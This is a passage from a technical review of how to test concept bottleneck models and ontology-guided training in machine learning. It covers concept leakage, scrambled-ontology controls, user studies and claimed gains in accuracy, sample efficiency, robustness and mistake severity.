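Before overwriting a unit, the builder should write down the expected effect, including which outputs should stay the same. Changing values that are already right when rounded is also a useful test. For a bird of species B, raising "striped" from 0.85 to 1 should not change the answer, because the unit already correctly indicates that the bird is striped. With the leak described above, however, the value crosses the threshold of 0.90 and the answer changes to species A.

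How well a unit detects a concept can differ from how well it controls the output, as the two-step questions put to AlignSAE showed. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found a similar gap when 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used a bottleneck model to diagnose skin conditions. Of their 93 adjustments to concepts, 44 switched a concept between present and absent, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments generally made the concept values more accurate, but not the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not give the concepts the same importance as people did.

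Passing this test doesn't rule out leakage. Concept embedding models respond well to corrections, although their vectors carry plenty of extra information.

If the network also has a residual channel, the builder should compare it with the named units by disabling each in turn. Replacing the disabled path's values with those from randomly chosen other inputs is safer than setting them all to zero, because the later layers may never have encountered all zeros. Suppose a model is 90% accurate with both paths, 60% with the named units alone and 89% with the residual channel alone. The named units then add almost nothing. If each path alone gave 88%, they would largely duplicate each other, and editing a named unit might have little effect because the residual channel could supply the same information. When Guide Labs removed the residual from Steerling-8B, it left both the named and discovered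 concepts in place, so that test could not show how much the named ones contribute on their own.

Adding a residual channel does not stop named units from leaking information beyond the concepts they are named for, either. Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model of x, y and z a third, unlabelled unit that could have represented the sign of z. It did so inconsistently across training runs, sometimes carrying information about x and y instead, and the two named units still leaked.

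### Meaningless names

If a network is as accurate with nonsense names as with real ones, its accuracy is no evidence that the names matter. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared descriptions of birds written by GPT-3 with random phrases of one to five English words. A classifier identified the species from scores for how well an image matched each description or phrase. With 512 random phrases, it was as accurate as with 512 descriptions. With 64 random phrases, its accuracy dropped sharply, presumably because 64 scores preserve much less of the image's representation.

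The same paper also tested phrases that paired random colours with "wings". These phrases began to outperform random words as the lists got shorter, which suggests that relevant meaning helps when there is room for only a few phrases. Just 16 carefully chosen phrases matched the accuracy of 312 human-defined attributes. A short list is easier to read, and it also makes the comparison with random words more informative.

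In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, adding a ReLU lowered the accuracy obtained with meaningless names, but rounding the values to yes or no may not stop meaningless concepts from carrying information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of yes-or-no concepts defined by random cuts through the data captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

This control tests the list as a whole. It doesn't replace the earlier tests, because an individual unit might match its name perfectly even in a network that would have been just as accurate with a nonsense list. Scrambling the links in a biological ontology is a similar control for relations.

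### How many concepts people can handle

A unit that passes every test is useful only if people can work with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed each of them ten photographs. Most participants marked which concepts from a list were present in each photograph. A formula that gave each concept a positive or negative weight then turned their marks into scores for four scenes, and the scene with the highest score was the prediction of the model's answer. The other participants saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

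| Explanation | Present concepts that people marked | Median time per photograph | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers chose photographs for which the formula gave the model's answer when all the concepts were marked correctly, so people fell short of 100% only because they missed concepts or saw ones that were not there. Concepts had only a small advantage over examples, and results varied widely between people.

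Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts in an explanation. This limit reflects participants' preferences more than their ability, since they made predictions about as well with 32 concepts as with 8. When offered explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. The participants knew little about machine learning, and developers looking for faults might accept longer lists.

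### Whether concepts improve decisions

Furby and colleagues also asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts were properties of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. The researchers divided the players into eight groups and measured how often each player chose the best move.

| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and concepts |
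|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Overall, concepts improved play, but the improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Letting players correct the concepts did not significantly improve play further. The study had about 13 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the interface, in which players adjusted yes-or-no concepts with sliders.

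The dermatology study was large enough to detect only a very large benefit. Participants who changed concepts diagnosed 78.6% of images correctly, and those who changed none diagnosed 78.0% correctly. Participants who changed none also agreed with the model more often, which Furby and colleagues interpret as excessive trust. But people probably change concepts when they already doubt the model's answer, which could also explain the difference in agreement.

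Bogani and colleagues' study of 705 people found little overall benefit from showing concepts alongside the model's answer. Concepts may help people catch the model's mistakes, though, which is one of the main reasons to show them. For emails that the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts as well as its answer were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The sparrow study showed no significant improvement for misclassified images. Among people who changed at least one concept, overall accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, compared with 79% for those who saw only the answer. That comparison is biased in favour of concepts, since the people left out may have been less motivated.

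In both studies, participants who changed concepts were also slightly more sceptical that the model could outperform a novice than participants who saw only its answer. This scepticism could help if the model deserves less trust, or do harm if visible mistakes about concepts lead people to reject good predictions.

People could also use names to tell developers which concepts a model should ignore. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students did this in six sessions, each covering four combinations of model and dataset. Six sessions are too few to establish how reliably people can judge which concepts a model should ignore.

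### Explanations built with an ontology

The clearest benefit for people comes from a method that leaves the network alone. Trepan Reloaded, published in 2021, approximates a trained network with a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an answer. An ontology helps choose the questions. The method multiplies each question's usefulness for predicting the network's answer by

ln(number of more specific concepts) / ln(total number of concepts)

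so it prefers general concepts. In an ontology of 13 concepts, a concept with 12 more specific ones keeps 97% of its score, and one with two keeps 27%.

The method's developers tested it on 63 volunteers, who used trees about loans or heart disease. Each volunteer worked with trees of three sizes, some made with the ontology and some without, and did not know which trees had been made with it.

| Task | Correct without ontology | Correct with ontology | Average time |
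|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tree to classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s → 24 s |
| Judge whether a feature can affect the decision | 78% | 90% | 28 s → 21 s |
| Find a change that would reverse the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s → 58 s |

People also rated the ontology-based trees as easier to understand. These trees agreed with the network only slightly less often than trees built without an ontology, on 88.2% of heart cases compared with 89.3%, and on 92.6% of loan cases compared with 92.8%.

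These gains are larger than those in most studies of concept bottlenecks, but the participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. The two kinds of tree also contained questions about different things. The ontology for loans had no entry for credit history or education, so the method left them out, and some of the improvement may have come from simpler questions. The experiment had no trees built with a scrambled ontology, which would have shown whether correct relations between the concepts mattered.

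## Testing whether an ontology improves generalisation

Saying that an ontology makes a network generalise better can mean that the network is more accurate on data like its training data, needs fewer training examples, loses less accuracy when the data change, or makes less serious mistakes. Ontologies can make mistakes less serious by shifting them towards categories related to the correct one, though often with some loss of accuracy. The evidence for the other benefits is weaker, mainly because few studies separate the effect of the ontology from that of the extra labels that come with it.

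| Claim | What to measure | What a fair comparison must hold equal |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | Accuracy on new examples from the same source | Training examples, labels, network size and training steps |
| Fewer examples | Accuracy at several sizes of training set | The number of labels as well as the number of examples |
| Robustness | Accuracy after a known change in the data | Labels, and accuracy before the change |
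| Less serious mistakes | Distance between wrong and right answers | The error rate, since extra minor mistakes lower the average |

Each test also needs two controls: one network with a randomised ontology and one with no ontology. Suppose a network reaches 80% accuracy with the real ontology and 70% with a randomised one. The real ontology helped if accuracy is 70% with no ontology, but if accuracy is 80% without one, the real ontology had no effect and the randomised one lowered accuracy.

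*SEAL* (2025) presents a method that sorts images into known and new categories with the help of coarse labels. On birds, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 51.2% when half of the coarse labels were random, and to 30.3% when all of them were. The paper concludes that its gains come from the meaning of the hierarchy, but the drop only shows that a wrong hierarchy lowers accuracy. Measuring how much the right one helps would require comparing the method with a version that uses no coarse labels.

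### How a constraint helps or hurts

Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no fact about each of four birds (robin, sparrow, eagle and penguin) and four mammals (dog, cat, horse and bat). There are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of answers. An ontology could require the answer to be the same within each group, which leaves 2² = 4 possible sets.

For "has feathers", the constraint is correct, and one bird and one mammal settle all eight answers. For "can fly", it is wrong about the penguin and the bat. The right set of answers is no longer among the four, and the best of them gets six animals right. The table compares this with a learner that remembers the animals it has seen and guesses about the rest:

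| Animals seen | No constraint | Constraint, "has feathers" | Constraint, "can fly", at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one of each group) | 62.5% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Even the wrong constraint can help when the learner has seen only two animals, but it does harm once the learner has seen more than four. Sutton described a similar pattern for built-in knowledge in general. If examples could override the constraint, the learner could start at 75% accuracy and still reach 100%. Scrambling the groups removes the benefit. If robin, sparrow, dog and cat formed one group and the other four animals another, a learner under the constraint could be right about "has feathers" for at most half the animals.

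Real networks don't guess about unfamiliar animals. They learn from data alone that robins resemble sparrows, which leaves less for an ontology to add.

### Gains from labels alone

An ontology usually brings extra labels, and these can improve a network even if nobody tells it how the labels are related. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, pretrained an image network on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as the standard ImageNet collection. They then trained it further on the standard collection's 1,000 classes. The pretraining images stayed the same, but the researchers replaced their labels with broader and broader categories from WordNet:

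| Pretraining labels | Number of classes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most specific | 21,843 | 82.51% |
| One level up | 5,995 | 81.28% |
| Two levels up | 2,281 | 80.26% |
| Four levels up | 519 | 77.53% |
| Nine levels up | 38 | 72.75% |
| No extra images | 1,000 | 77.91% |

With 519 classes or fewer, the additional images did not help. Hong and colleagues offer an explanation, which they proved for a simplified network and simplified data. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs learns the features that all cats share and neglects those of particular breeds, so it fails on pictures in which the common features are missing. A network trained to name the breeds also learns the breed features and can classify those pictures.

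Finer labels help only if they follow real differences. In a second experiment, the final task was to sort photographs of living things into 11 broad groups, and the researchers varied only the labels used in pretraining. Biological categories gave the lowest error when there were more than about a hundred of them. Clusters that a program found within each of the 11 groups did better than clusters that cut across the groups, and random labels did worst. Error rose again when the labels became too fine. Random labels disrupt more than the hierarchy, though, because they group unrelated images. A scrambled hierarchy would keep each species intact and change only how the species are grouped.

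Broad labels may still improve the structure of a representation. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) found that training with everyday categories such as "dog", alone or alongside specific ones such as "Dalmatian", produced representations that better matched the category hierarchy and generalised in a more human-like way.

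The 2020 bottleneck results show how easily a builder could credit the bottleneck for an improvement that comes partly or wholly from training on the concept labels. On the knee X-rays, a network that learned the labels as a side task, with no bottleneck, achieved about 70% of the best bottlenecks' improvement. On the birds, this side-task network had the lowest error of all. The bird labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so they amount to a single table of 22,400 facts (200 species × 112 concepts).

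### Accuracy on the same kind of data

Some recent methods that train with a hierarchy improve ordinary accuracy. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) compared eight training losses on bird photographs under identical conditions. Its hierarchy-aware loss, combined with the standard technique of label smoothing, gave the best results for four of six network designs. On aircraft, the hierarchy-aware loss alone did at least as well as the usual loss in 59 of 70 families, with an average gain of 7.21%. Identical training conditions rule out differences in data and effort as explanations. Training with a scrambled hierarchy would test whether the real relations matter.

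Other results are null. In *H²EDL* (2026), a standard classifier reached 32.9% balanced accuracy on skin images, compared with 32.0% for a version with a built-in hierarchy. On aircraft, the hierarchical version was ahead by only about 0.6 percentage points. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) found that training a classifier for diatoms, a kind of microscopic alga, at every level from class to species did not improve species accuracy. It did improve accuracy at the broader levels, which the paper attributes to the extra training signal there. A species label already implies the genus and family, so the extra labels added no information about the images and only changed which errors training penalised.

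Vision-language models, which take both images and text, often name a species correctly but get its broader group wrong. In *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, Li, Zheng and Ling (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason through the levels of a biological taxonomy. On photographs of plants, animals and fungi, it beat the original 72-billion-parameter version by over 10%, both at naming the most specific category and at getting all the levels right. The larger model had no such training, so the two differed in data and labels as well as size. The result shows that the training helped more than a tenfold increase in size on this task, but not which part of the training was responsible.

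Much of this work aims at consistency between levels of the taxonomy. He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models*, add a training penalty that improves this consistency. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports fewer contradictions and more images classified correctly at every level, though its method assumes a complete and balanced taxonomy. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tests models with a four-choice question at each level, using similar-looking categories as the wrong options.

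A model can improve on such measures without becoming more accurate at any level. Suppose it is right 90% of the time at each of six levels. If its errors at different levels are independent, it gets all six right for 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of images. If the errors all fall on the same images, it gets all six right for 90%. A fair baseline would therefore take the model's predicted species and look up its genus and family in the taxonomy, which makes the levels consistent without further training.

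### Learning from fewer examples

In the strongest result for concept labels, a sequential bottleneck matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter as many knee X-rays. But each X-ray had ten concept grades as well as the final grade, so the bottleneck used about 11/4 = 2.75 times as many labels. It is still useful where X-rays are scarce and a radiologist is already looking at each one. On the birds, Koh and colleagues found that the joint bottleneck did only slightly better than the ordinary network when training data was limited.

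Controls with scrambled hierarchies have given mixed results. *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021) trained a network to recognise new instruments from a few recordings, using a standard classification of instruments. It then tried ten versions of the classification scrambled by swapping instruments at random. The network trained with the best scrambled version did about as well as the one trained with the real classification, and the network trained with the worst did significantly worse than the baseline. Picking the best of ten favours the scrambled versions, but the variation among them shows that a single one is not enough for a control.

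**Learning structure from people's judgements.** The most extensive experiment on few-shot learning did not use a hand-written ontology. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started from THINGS, a dataset in which people looked at three pictures and chose the odd one out. It has 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects. The method, which Nature published in 2025, has three steps:

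1. Adjust the representation of a strong image model, SigLIP-So400m, so that its choices resemble people's. Its agreement with them rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the ceiling of 66.7% set by disagreements between people.
2. Have this "teacher" judge ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures. Two pictures in each set come from the same cluster and the third from another.
3. Train other models, the "students", to imitate the teacher's judgements.

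In the third step, a softmax turns the similarities of the three possible pairs into shares. For a dog, an owl and a truck, the teacher might give the dog–owl pair a share of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.1 each. The loss penalises the student for giving different shares. The teacher is necessary because models trained directly on the small set of human judgements overfit and forget earlier skills (Lampinen and Greff, 2025, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*).

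The student models' representations became more hierarchical, even though the models were not given a hierarchy. Representations of pictures from the same broad WordNet category moved closer together, and those from different categories moved apart. One model originally placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but afterwards placed them near other animals.

With one labelled picture per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. The self-supervised model DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on pet breeds. Most of the few-shot gain remained when Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students to imitate the same teacher without the adjustment to human judgements. The adjusted teacher produced higher accuracy than the unadjusted one in 80 of 110 combinations, a small but statistically significant effect. Most of the gain therefore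 came from imitating a stronger model, and a minor part came from human structure.

### Robustness when the data change

Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts stop a network from relying on backgrounds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, the researchers reassigned the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grass. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the concept bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%.

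The likely reason is that a concept such as "black wings" applies to many species, which appeared in front of many backgrounds. The background therefore predicts the concept poorly, even though it predicts the species perfectly. Still, the bottlenecks misclassified about half of the birds. The test also compared them only with a network that had no concept labels, so it can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the labels. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily have helped.

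The choice of concepts seems to affect generalisation. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) used pictures of land birds and water birds, most of them in their usual surroundings. Retraining a linear bottleneck with only the concepts that described birds raised accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings by about 13 percentage points, while retraining it with only background concepts lowered that accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Deleting the background concepts from another bottleneck without retraining it raised accuracy by 40 points for land birds on water but lowered it by 23 points for water birds on land.

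*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared a standard classifier and a bottleneck built on the same pretrained network, testing both on images with changes to geometry and content. The bottleneck was not consistently more robust, and the two models were sensitive in different ways.

Muttenthaler and colleagues' student models improved on BREEDS, a set of tests in which a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. They also improved by an average of 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that tend to fool image models. Overall, the gains were comparable to those from adversarial training, a method designed for robustness. The human judgements may matter more here than in few-shot learning, because even the teacher model, which had no stronger model to imitate, improved on BREEDS after training on its own adjusted judgements.

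### Less serious mistakes

Mistaking a person for a tree is worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree, but both errors lower accuracy by the same amount. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) measured the severity of a mistake by how far up the hierarchy one has to go to find a category that includes both the correct and the predicted class. They found that the error rate of well-known image networks had fallen sharply over the years, but the severity of the remaining mistakes had hardly changed.

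They tried two ways to reduce it. One replaces the usual target, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, with soft labels that give related classes some credit:

target for class A = exp(−βd(A, C)) / Σ exp(−βd(B, C))

where C is the right class, d is the distance in the hierarchy, and the sum is over all classes B. Suppose the right class is "dog", "wolf" is at a distance of 0.5 and "oak" at 1. With β = 4, the targets are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A smaller β gives more credit to relatives. The other method splits the loss for "dog" into a part for recognising an animal and a part for recognising which animal it is, and gives the broader part more weight. A setting α controls how much more.

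The table shows results for 1,010 kinds of organism. Severity per picture counts a correct answer as 0.

| Training | Pictures wrong | Severity per mistake | Severity per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |
| Weighted loss, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| Weighted loss, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |

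The mild settings made mistakes slightly less serious without reducing accuracy. The strong settings made the average mistake less serious but caused so many more mistakes that severity per picture rose. On a 608-class subset of ImageNet, neither method lowered severity per picture at any reported setting. A strong setting could still suit a user who cares mainly about the worst mistakes, because each step up the hierarchy can bring in many more unrelated classes.

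Bertinetto and colleagues then scrambled the hierarchy. Mistakes were much more serious when measured on the scrambled hierarchy, so the networks could not easily learn to confuse classes that look nothing alike. But in several settings, networks trained on the scrambled hierarchy were more accurate than those trained on the real one, possibly because the real hierarchy gives credit to the classes that are hardest to tell apart. The real relations therefore made mistakes less serious but did not reduce their number in those settings.

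Shi (2026), in *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?*, studied the related task of retrieving photographs of birds from the same genus or family but a different species. A network trained on the true taxonomy did much better than one trained on a scrambled taxonomy of the same shape. Since the true taxonomy also determines the score, this mainly shows that the network learned the tree it was given. When Shi changed only the loss, keeping the taxonomy, network size and training time the same, the average score for genus and family rose by 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A weak result with one loss therefore doesn't prove that an ontology is useless.

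The order of taxonomic names in training text can matter. *AnimalCLAP* (2026) trained a model on animal sounds paired with text that lists each animal's class, order, family, genus and species. Shuffling these names lowered accuracy, and the model's wrong guesses were less often from the right genus or family. A fixed order might help simply because it is predictable. Listing the names from narrow to broad every time would test that.

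### Where the benefit shrinks

Few studies measure how the benefit of an ontology changes with the amount of data. One exception is the comparison of P-NET with a dense network, in which P-NET's advantage was clear only with 500 tumours or fewer. That advantage may have come from the biology or from sparse wiring.

With human similarity judgements, the gain depends more on the starting model than on the number of judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept most of the few-shot gain with as little as a hundredth of the machine-made judgements. Models that already performed well gained less. SigLIP2, the strongest of the image-and-text models they compared, still improved on most few-shot tests, but the effect on altered versions of ImageNet was negligible or harmful. A larger model can still gain more than a smaller one. Among models trained only on ImageNet, average accuracy with ten examples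 per class rose by 2.4 percentage points for one with 22 million parameters and by 8.3 points for one with 305 million.

These measurements come from image models and a cancer classifier. For language models, the scaling experiments behind Steerling-8B estimated the penalty for using named concepts, but they included no comparison with a scrambled concept library, so they did not test whether the names' human meaning mattered.
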